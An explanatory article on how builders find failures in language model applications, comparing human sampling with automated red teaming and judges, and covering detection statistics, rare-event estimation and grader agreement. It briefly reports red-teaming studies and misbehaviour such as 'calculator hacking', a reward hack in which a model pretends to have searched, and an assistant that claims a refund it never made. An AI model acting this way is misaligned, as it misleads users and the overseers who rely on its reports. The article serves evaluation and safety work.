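# Human sampling and automated evaluation for finding failures in language model applications

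## What the two methods are and what each is asked to find

A language model application is a product, such as a bank's support chatbot or an airport's virtual concierge, that combines a language model with the instructions, tools, data sources and filters its builder has put around it. A failure is an output or action that breaks the application's stated policy or harms someone, whether or not anybody provoked it. People who build or audit these applications look for failures in two main ways. In sampling-based human evaluation, human graders read a sample, usually a random one, of what the application has produced and mark each output against a written standard. In automated evaluation, other models test the application and grade the results, thousands of conversations at a time.

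Human sampling and automated evaluation usually start from different inputs, so automated evaluation is often not just a cheaper version of human sampling. A count of failures means little without knowing which inputs produced it.

### One refund assistant, two methods

Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers in a chat window and can pay refunds through a tool, a function in the shop's software that the model can call. Under the shop's rules, the assistant must verify who the customer is before it pays, never refund more than $100, and never promise anything that the written returns policy rules out. The case adapts a worked example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

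To evaluate the assistant by human sampling, the shop first chooses a population of outputs to study. It could choose all September conversations or only those in which the assistant called the refund tool, and the failure rate will probably differ between the two. Suppose it chooses the refund-tool conversations, of which there are 40,000. The shop then draws 500 of them at random, so that each has the same chance of selection.

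Then someone has to write the grading standard. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it, and the same criterion suits a grading standard. "The assistant paid before it verified identity" would meet it, but "The assistant handled the refund badly" would not. Graders also need to see more than the chat text. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run including its tool calls, from the outcome, the state the run leaves behind in the shop's systems. An assistant can write that the refund is on its way when the database holds no refund, and a grader who reads only the chat will miss the failure.

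If the graders find 10 failures among the 500, the shop estimates that 2 per cent of refund conversations fail, or about 800 of the 40,000, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. The share of all outputs in a stated population that are failures is called the prevalence.

The automated method starts with inputs, which the shop can collect, from old complaints for instance, or have a model write. A model or program that writes inputs meant to make the application fail is an automated tester. A variant is the simulated customer, who usually just wants to get something done. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe how the digital bank Nubank uses simulated customers to test its card-support agents. A model plays the customer and responds to each message from the agent. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator intercepts the call and returns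 an invented result that fits the scenario, so the agent can work through a whole case without touching the bank's real systems. The shop could test its refund assistant on ten thousand simulated angry customers this way without paying any real refunds. As Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves the back end untested, so the simulation won't reveal a bug in the real payment system.

Next, an automated judge, which is a model or classifier, labels every conversation as a failure or not. Plain code can do some of this work, such as checking whether a refund exceeded $100, and Anthropic recommends such fixed checks wherever they are sufficient. A model handles what code cannot, such as checking whether the assistant misdescribed the returns policy.

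Finally, people review what the judge flagged. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate, and that those that raise many false alarms should only suggest candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm. But this review corrects only the false alarms, because nobody reads the outputs that the judge passed. To learn about the failures among those, the shop needs a calibration set, a batch of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled, which must include some that the judge passed.

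### Who writes the inputs, and who judges

In the first procedure, customers supplied the inputs and people judged the outputs. In the second, models did both. The source of the inputs and the choice of judge can be varied independently, and practitioners have tried every combination.

When live users supply the inputs, either people or models can judge the outputs. Anthropic advises teams to sample transcripts and read them every week. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used models as judges in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In their method, called deployment simulation, they took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and had GPT-5 graders label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

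People who write inputs on purpose are usually red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Programs can red team too. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on one such exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, where participants attacked a single model and a team of judges worked through the weekend to evaluate each submitted report by hand. OpenAI has also paired human attackers with a model as judge, though a model helped write the prompts too. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 used red teamers' prompts for the image generator DALL-E 3 as seeds to write further prompts. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused the forbidden requests or sufficiently rewrote them.

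People can also judge what automated attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial testing to check the automated judges that normally score such tests, and reports that the judges did only slightly better than chance. When the testing firm PRISM Eval tested AskMax, the visitor chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, models did both the attacking and the judging. An automated tester refined its prompts based on earlier replies, and a model scored each reply, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from a Singapore government agency. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that a second firm added synthetic prompts that imitated ordinary travellers.

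| Who supplies the inputs | People judge | Models judge |
|---|---|---|
| Live users | Anthropic: weekly reading of sampled transcripts | Williams and colleagues: GPT-5 graders on replies to real conversation openings |
| Human testers | CSET: DEF CON judges read every report by hand | Ahmad and colleagues: GPT-4 classifier on prompts seeded by red teamers |
| Automated testers | *A Coin Flip for Safety*: human labels on adversarial test outputs | IMDA: automated tester and model judge on the Changi Airport chatbot |

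The choice of judge mostly affects cost and how far one can trust each label. Anthropic rates human graders as the gold standard but slow and expensive, and model graders as scalable but variable from run to run and in need of calibration against people. The choice of inputs affects what one can conclude from the labels taken together. So if someone reports that automated evaluation "found more failures", the reason may be harder inputs, more inputs, or a judge that labels acceptable outputs as failures.

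### History

Inspection by random sample is far older than language models, but automated testing of chatbots by other models is recent. In February 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. They wrote that human annotation was too expensive to yield many or varied test cases. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported on a large-scale human version, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models and rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 of those workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Model judges first became widely used for rating chat quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences over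 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. However, preferring one answer to another is a different task from deciding whether an answer breaks a policy.

### Discovering, measuring, demonstrating

A tester may want to discover a previously unknown kind of failure, measure how often a known kind occurs, or show that a failure is possible. These aims call for different inputs.

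Measuring a failure rate calls for a random sample. If a share *p* of the population fails, every random draw has probability *p* of being a failure, and the share of failures in the sample equals *p* on average. This holds even if nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failures. Williams and colleagues likewise say that once their sample of simulated conversations is representative, coverage depends largely on drawing enough conversations and having a grader sensitive enough to notice the misbehaviour.

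An adversarial tester breaks this link on purpose by picking inputs that are likely to cause failures, so the resulting percentage depends on the tester as much as on the application. For example, Perez and colleagues put half a million model-written questions to a chatbot, and their classifier marked 3.7 per cent of the replies as offensive. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, the figure for the same chatbot rose above 40 per cent. Neither figure measures how often real users get offensive replies, because no real user wrote any of the questions.

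Such a figure is usually called the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts or scenarios that the testers count as having made the system fail. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate describes one testing session and may differ if the test is repeated. They add that a banking chatbot needs to be tested with attacks that concern banking, and that comparing applications by attack success rate alone can mislead.

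Adversarial search is much better suited than random sampling to showing that a failure is possible. Suppose one refund conversation in 100,000 contains wording that gets the assistant to pay without an identity check. A random sample of 500 conversations will almost certainly miss it. But a customer who finds the wording can reuse it and post it online, so its rarity in last month's traffic doesn't make it safe to ignore. A weakness like this, which lets some class of inputs produce failures repeatedly, is called a vulnerability.

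A model's replies vary from run to run, so one bad reply does not quite establish a vulnerability. According to CSET, the DEF CON organisers therefore made participants prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. When a search finds no failures, Perez and colleagues treat that as evidence of low risk only for the kind of inputs the tester tried. Those inputs should follow from a threat model, which lists the harms, attackers and settings the test is meant to cover. If the shop's threat model contains only outsiders who want free money, its tester may never play an honest customer who misreads the returns policy.

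Both methods can find failures that nobody was looking for. A person reading random transcripts can notice something odd that no rubric mentions, if it is common enough to appear in the sample. Red teamers can also find unexpected failures. Ahmad and colleagues mention that testers of GPT-4o's speech features caught the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. On the automated side, Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that their audit would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. This was a new form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted.

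Automation is limited because an ordinary judge looks only for what its instructions describe. CSET observes that an automation framework cannot determine which kinds of flaw a team should test for. Running more tests doesn't fix this. When Perez and colleagues trained their tester hardest, 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word, because it had found a pattern that worked and kept repeating it. A thousand failures found by such a tester may all be examples of the same flaw.

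Practical guides divide the work in similar ways but use different terms. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for developers, recommends evals (fixed tests with a grader) for measuring whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming for adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. IMDA assigns anticipated risks to benchmarks and blind spots to red teaming, but it also counts tests with harmless simulated customers as red teaming, so two teams that both report red teaming a chatbot may have tested it in quite different ways.

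### Counting a judge's mistakes

Both methods end with a judge's decision, so we need names for the judge's mistakes. Suppose people have correctly labelled 10,000 refund conversations, and an automated judge has labelled the same ones. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
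| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is 200 out of 10,000, or 2 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags (180 of 200, or 90 per cent). Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes (9,310 of 9,800, or 95 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures (180 of 670, or about 27 per cent). It helps to check which class a paper calls "positive", because changing the class swaps sensitivity and specificity. Srivastava and colleagues use "positive" for acceptable replies in their text and for successful attacks in their table.

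If a judge catches 90 per cent of failures and correctly passes 95 per cent of acceptable conversations, nearly three out of four of its flags are still false alarms. Acceptable conversations outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are failures. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, precision, the share of flags that are real failures, equals *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). The judge flags 6.7 per cent of conversations, so if the shop took that as its failure rate, its estimate would be more than three times the true rate of 2 per cent.

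If the same judge reviews 10,000 conversations from an adversarial tester that makes the assistant fail 40 per cent of the time, it flags 3,600 of the 4,000 failures and 300 of the 6,000 acceptable conversations. Its precision rises to 92 per cent, although the judge has not changed. This calculation assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same on adversarial inputs, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt.

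## How rare a failure can be before a human sample misses it

The shop's graders found 10 failures among 500 refund conversations because failures were common there, at 1 in 50. If only 1 in 5,000 conversations had failed, about nine out of ten samples of that size would have contained no failures, and the shop might well have concluded that its assistant was fine.

### The detection formula and the rule of three

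Suppose a share *p* of an application's outputs are failures, and graders draw *n* outputs at random. Each draw is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all of them are acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For small *p* this is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, where *np* is the average number of failures in a sample of size *n*. A sample that contains one failure on average will contain at least one about 63 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent requires a sample three times as large.

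The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample is clean. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If graders find no failures in *n* outputs, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the prevalence is below about 3/*n*, meaning that if it were any higher, a sample of that size would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time. So if the shop's graders read 500 conversations and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 240 of the month's 40,000 refund conversations.

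### Missed failures and repeated turns

Both results assume that graders recognise every failure they read. If they catch only a share *s* of failures (their sensitivity), the probability that a random output is a failure and they catch it is *ps*. The chance of finding at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, and the bound from a clean sample becomes 3/(*ns*). With a sensitivity of 60 per cent, the shop's clean sample of 500 rules out only rates above 1 per cent, or 400 conversations a month. An automated judge with the same sensitivity would weaken the bound by the same factor, but it can grade many more outputs.

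The formula also assumes independent draws, and turns from one conversation are seldom independent. An assistant that gets the returns policy wrong in its second reply will probably repeat the mistake in its third. If each conversation fails either at every turn or at none, 1,000 turns from 100 conversations give the same chance of detection as 100 independent draws. For less extreme cases, statisticians usually divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of turns from each conversation and ρ runs from 0 (turns from one conversation are no more alike than any others) to 1 (they all get the same label). With ten turns per conversation and ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 turns are equivalent to about 180 independent draws. This correction was designed for the precision of an estimated rate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of detection.

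The easiest remedy is to draw one turn from each conversation. OpenAI's deployment simulation study seems to have nearly done this for GPT-5.4, since Williams and colleagues report about 700,000 conversations and about as many sampled items. Even so, one customer may have started several of the conversations.

### A worked example with GPT-5.4's rates

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues ran automated graders over real ChatGPT conversations and reported the rate of each of their 20 kinds of misbehaviour per 100,000 assistant turns. For the table, we treat three of those rates as exact and assume that outputs are sampled independently and that human graders spend three minutes on each output and catch every failure in the sample.

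| Misbehaviour | Rate per 100,000 turns | Chance of a case in 300 outputs | Chance of a case in 1,000 outputs | Outputs for a 95% chance | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 62% | 96% | about 930 | 46 hours |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 10% | 30% | about 8,500 | 425 hours |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1% | 4% | about 65,000 | 3,250 hours |

A sample of 1,000 is therefore quite likely to catch the most common misbehaviour on OpenAI's list but unlikely to catch the others. One of these is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. One person would have to grade full-time for more than ten weeks to be reasonably sure of seeing a single case.

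Estimating a failure's rate also takes a much larger sample than finding a single case. A sample of 8,500 turns contains three cases of calculator hacking on average. If graders found exactly three, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to about 103 per 100,000. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, they would need about 96 cases, which would take about 270,000 turns.

Assuming that human graders catch every failure they review is also generous here, because a person who reads only the chat text has little chance of noticing what the model did with its browser. OpenAI's graders had more information, since they also read the model's reasoning for categories like this one. If human graders caught a third of the cases, the 425 hours would become 1,275.

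The measured rates are uncertain too. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 20,000 acceptable turns would add 5 per 100,000 to every category's rate, more than the entire reported rate for extremism. OpenAI validated its graders beforehand, but Williams and colleagues still describe the rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect.

### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

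The calculations so far concern a known kind of failure. Williams and colleagues also wanted to test the claim that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misbehaviour to ChatGPT. No sample can show that the rate of every conceivable misbehaviour is zero, so they preregistered a method for calculating the lowest rate at which they should detect a new kind in their audit.

With about 700,000 sampled items, the rule of three would put that rate at 3/700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000. Their threshold is 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times as high. Most of the difference arises because they assumed only that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. For a 95 per cent chance of ten or more sightings, the sample must contain 15.7 on average instead of 3, which raises the threshold to 2.2 per 100,000.

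The rest comes from allowing for several new kinds at once. If ten existed and each had a 5 per cent chance of slipping through, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 50 per cent. OpenAI's team therefore assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and divided the 5 per cent among them, leaving 0.5 per cent for each. The chances of missing each kind then add up to at most 5 per cent, whether or not the kinds occur independently. Written out, the threshold θ is the smallest rate for which

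Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10.

This requires 20 sightings on average, and 20/700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, or about one turn in 35,000.

The limit of ten kinds matters little, since a hundred kinds would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption of perfect recall at ten sightings matters much more, because an audit that does not recognise a behaviour as misbehaviour will miss it however often it occurs. There is little evidence for such recall, and Williams and colleagues themselves describe the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking as limited evidence, based on one relatively prevalent behaviour.

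The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Even if every assumption holds, a new kind just under the threshold would still occur about 28 times per million turns. Human graders would need 35,000 hours to read the same sample at three minutes an item.

### Stratified sampling

Most of the outputs that graders label in a random sample are acceptable. If an easily obtained signal suggests where failures are likely, graders can read more outputs there. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups, draw a random sample from each, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of the population to estimate the overall rate.

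The shop's automated judge could provide the signal. With the error rates from the earlier example, it would flag 2,680 of the 40,000 refund conversations, including 720 failures, and pass 37,320, including 80 failures. A random sample of 500 conversations contains about 10 failures. If graders read 250 flagged and 250 passed conversations instead, they can expect to find about 68. The raw failure rate would then be 14 per cent, but the weights bring the estimate back to 2 per cent on average. The standard error falls from 0.63 to 0.33 percentage points, about what a random sample of 1,800 would give. These methods change which outputs people read, but people still do the judging.

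The gain depends on the signal, though, and stratifying can make unfamiliar failures harder to find. Suppose a new kind of failure affects 0.5 per cent of conversations and the judge passes all of them. A random sample of 500 has a 92 per cent chance of including a case. The stratified sample has a 74 per cent chance, because it draws only half its conversations from the passed group.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling schemes on DistilBERT, a small language model used here to label texts as positive or negative. The signal used to guide the sampling was the model's confidence or a related measure of its uncertainty. With 200 labels, stratified sampling exposed 70 to 79 errors on average, depending on the dataset and the signal, while simple random sampling exposed 16 to 23.

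However, it estimated the model's accuracy less well than simple random sampling did, probably because it drew too few texts from the large group of easy ones, where each error found carries a heavy weight. Unequal-probability sampling gives each doubtful text a higher chance of selection and corrects for this afterwards. It exposed more errors (68 to 85) than the stratified scheme and had less estimation error.

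DistilBERT was wrong on 8 to 11 per cent of these texts, so Asgari and colleagues did not test rare failures. A chatbot's reply also has no comparable single confidence score, so a builder would have to find another signal.

### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling can only pick from outputs that already exist. A log, or a test that asks each question once, may contain no example of a very rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6 per cent of them. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of them. An automated judge labelled the replies because three million per model were too many for people to read.

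Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed to estimate how often such failures occur. The tester builds an altered version of the model that fails more often and samples replies from it. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of reply *x* under the real model and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, each failure counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a failure. A harmful reply that is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model adds one ten-thousandth to the count. Dividing the weighted count by the number of sampled replies gives an unbiased estimate of the real model's failure rate, as long as the altered model can produce every failing reply that the real one can.

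Importance sampling also works on inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can compute the ratio of each input's probability in real use to its probability under the method. One usually can't do this for an ordinary automated tester, because nobody knows how likely a real customer was to type what the tester wrote. The tester's attack success rate therefore can't simply be converted into a prevalence.

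Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) the top prediction of a very small model. They measured the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, using about four billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find any cases. Their two importance sampling methods did better than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. All four did better than plain sampling, though one of the extrapolation methods was only barely better.

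Later work has moved from single tokens to whole replies. Angell and colleagues made the altered model by adjusting the real one's internal activations, and report that they matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They checked their estimates against a plain sample of 10,000 replies per request, and left out requests whose sample contained no harmful reply. By the rule of three, a sample of 10,000 with no harmful replies cannot rule out rates below 3 in 10,000, so this comparison does little to check the method on much rarer failures.

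In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much lower probabilities by choosing events whose true probability they could establish independently. They retrained a copy of the model to make each event more likely. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, defined by the presence of particular tokens, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the retraining counted. The estimates are still coarse. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of repeated estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability.

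An altered model may also fail mostly in one easy way and rarely in others. Yang and colleagues explain that a rarely sampled failure then gets a very large weight when it does appear, so estimates vary widely from run to run. If it never appears, the estimate is too low. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can misdirect auditing effort, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring estimates that accounts for this difference.

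The judge's errors also limit how rare a failure importance sampling can measure. The method estimates how often the judge would flag a reply, so even a tiny rate of false alarms can far exceed the true rate of a very rare failure. The tests on the rarest events avoided this problem by using events that code can check exactly, but few policy breaches can be checked that way.

Anyone auditing a deployed application faces two more obstacles. First, Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from a provider doesn't have. Second, both methods estimate the failure rate for one fixed prompt at a time. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to provoke a failure, the estimated chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to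 the rate in real traffic.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals. It draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, searches near them for prompts with worse responses, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent the worst thousandth of the original distribution. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

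This works only for failures that come in degrees, because the search has to rank acceptable responses by how close they are to failing. Eshra and colleagues mainly ranked them by length. Their prompts are strings of tokens picked by a random procedure, and they state that the probabilities do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A tester can also use the most failure-prone queries seen so far to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Probabilities far below 1 are still informative, so the method can produce a forecast even if no test reply has failed.

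The forecast relies on the highest elicitation probability rising in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of 2.67, a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 would have an exponent of 1.78, a probability of about 1.7 per cent. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

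The researchers tested the method on queries that a model had written to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of models and sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. About a third of these worst-query forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

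Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. Measuring the probability of any harmful reply requires sampling each query a hundred times or more, which Jones and colleagues did only on a smaller scale. Human graders could not label that many replies, so in practice this method requires automated evaluation. It also depends heavily on ten data points and on future queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries.

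### Inputs outside the sampled population

If an input never occurs in the population that the graders draw from, the failures it causes have a prevalence *p* of zero there, so the chance of finding one, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is zero for any sample size *n*. Weighting the sample doesn't help, because the sample contains no such inputs.

Populations usually have gaps of this kind. The ChatGPT conversations behind the GPT-5.4 figures came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, API traffic, and any conversation with a file attached, so a failure that occurs only with an uploaded file could not have appeared among the 700,000 items.

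Other inputs are missing because nobody has sent them yet. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may start using a model in new settings once it is capable enough. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not bring out the risks of a new model's added abilities, even with stratified or importance sampling. If the shop first lets its assistant issue store credit in October, graders who read every September conversation will find no mishandled credits.

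## How far human graders agree with one another

The sample sizes above depend on graders recognising a failure when they read one, and builders also use human labels to check automated judges. Most policy breaches have no answer key, so builders usually test human labels by having several people grade the same outputs separately and comparing the results. This checks the grading, regardless of where the inputs came from. Disagreement shows that some labels are wrong or that the standard doesn't settle the question, but graders who agree may still share a mistake.

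### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the shop's graders read the same random sample of 500 refund conversations. Each flags 10, and five of those are the same.

| | Grader B flags | Grader B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grader A passes | 5 | 485 | 490 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

They agree on 490 of the 500 conversations, or 98 per cent, which sounds excellent. But if each had flagged 10 conversations at random without reading any, they would still have agreed on about 96 per cent, because both would have passed nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

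κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₑ* is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which several of the studies below use, takes the same values in those two cases and works for more than two graders.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are, even when the graders' skill stays the same. Suppose each grader catches 90 per cent of failures and correctly passes 95 per cent of acceptable outputs, and that they make mistakes independently. If half the outputs are failures, they agree 86 per cent of the time and kappa is 0.72. If 2 per cent are failures, they agree 90 per cent of the time but kappa is only 0.23.

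That drop reflects a real problem, because at 2 per cent prevalence most of each grader's flags are false alarms, as they were for the judge with the same error rates, and each grader repeats only about 28 per cent of the other's flags. It doesn't mean that the graders have become careless. A kappa from a test set full of failures will also overstate how well the same people would agree on ordinary traffic. Publishing the full table of counts helps readers avoid both mistakes.

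Kappa falls in the same way when almost every case is a failure. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, an automated judge agreed with two experts on 78 to 87 per cent of 100 dialogues, yet kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that both the judge and the experts labelled most of the sample harmful.

### Clinicians grading mental health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the topic. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figures are raw agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians marked half the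 responses undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if they marked a fifth undesirable.

The same clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If clinicians make random errors equally often for both models, the errors tend to shrink the measured difference, so a comparison of rates can be valid even when individual labels are unreliable.

Graders agreed considerably more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians, three to each conversation, graded 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, many of whom were at some risk of suicide. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or gave a crisis line, which determined one of four ratings on each of five dimensions. The clinicians trained together beforehand,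 and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback.

All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75 per cent of cases, and any two of them agreed in about 83 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. In 27.5 per cent of the disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement in the same field. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists used five-point scales to score 360 single replies from four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Values below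 0.40 conventionally count as poor reliability.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD. Disagreement was 0.14 of a point higher for suicidal thoughts than for ADHD, a small but statistically significant difference. Like low kappa, low reliability can occur when nearly every reply gets a similar score, because there is little variation for graders to agree about. One psychiatrist's average scores on the two harm scales, for example, were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5.

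The graders disagreed most about whether replies made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that only those reminding users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the replies that the second gave a 4.

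Bentley and colleagues' form already specified that a chatbot that fails to disclose its AI status should be rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so the clinicians could agree on the rating whatever they personally thought of the rule. They also all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. An alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that trained clinicians can apply this form consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might not accept its rules.

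*VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the test, also credits the test's narrower questions and flow structure with helping automated judges match the clinicians. Safety isn't always the most disputed quality. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians agreed with one another more often about safety than about which reply they preferred overall.

### Experts and crowd workers

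Clinicians are expensive, so many builders use crowd workers instead. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, of various ages and ethnic groups, to grade the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 graders for poor work, leaving 104 labels per conversation. They counted a grader's label as unsafe if the grader answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

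A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the labels. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the expert saw a safety problem and the crowd majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4 per cent. A builder who replaced these experts with a crowd majority would therefore miss a large share of the failures the experts found.

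However, these experts were in-house staff who also write the guidelines for graders. Some of the gap may come from their knowing company policy better rather than recognizing harm better. Their judgments are clearly the better standard for finding policy breaches, but less clearly so for finding what ordinary users would experience as harmful.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within demographic groups, and the ranking depended on the measure. Latine graders had the highest inter-rater reliability, the family of measures that includes kappa. White graders had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. A claim that one group grades more consistently than another therefore needs checking on both measures.

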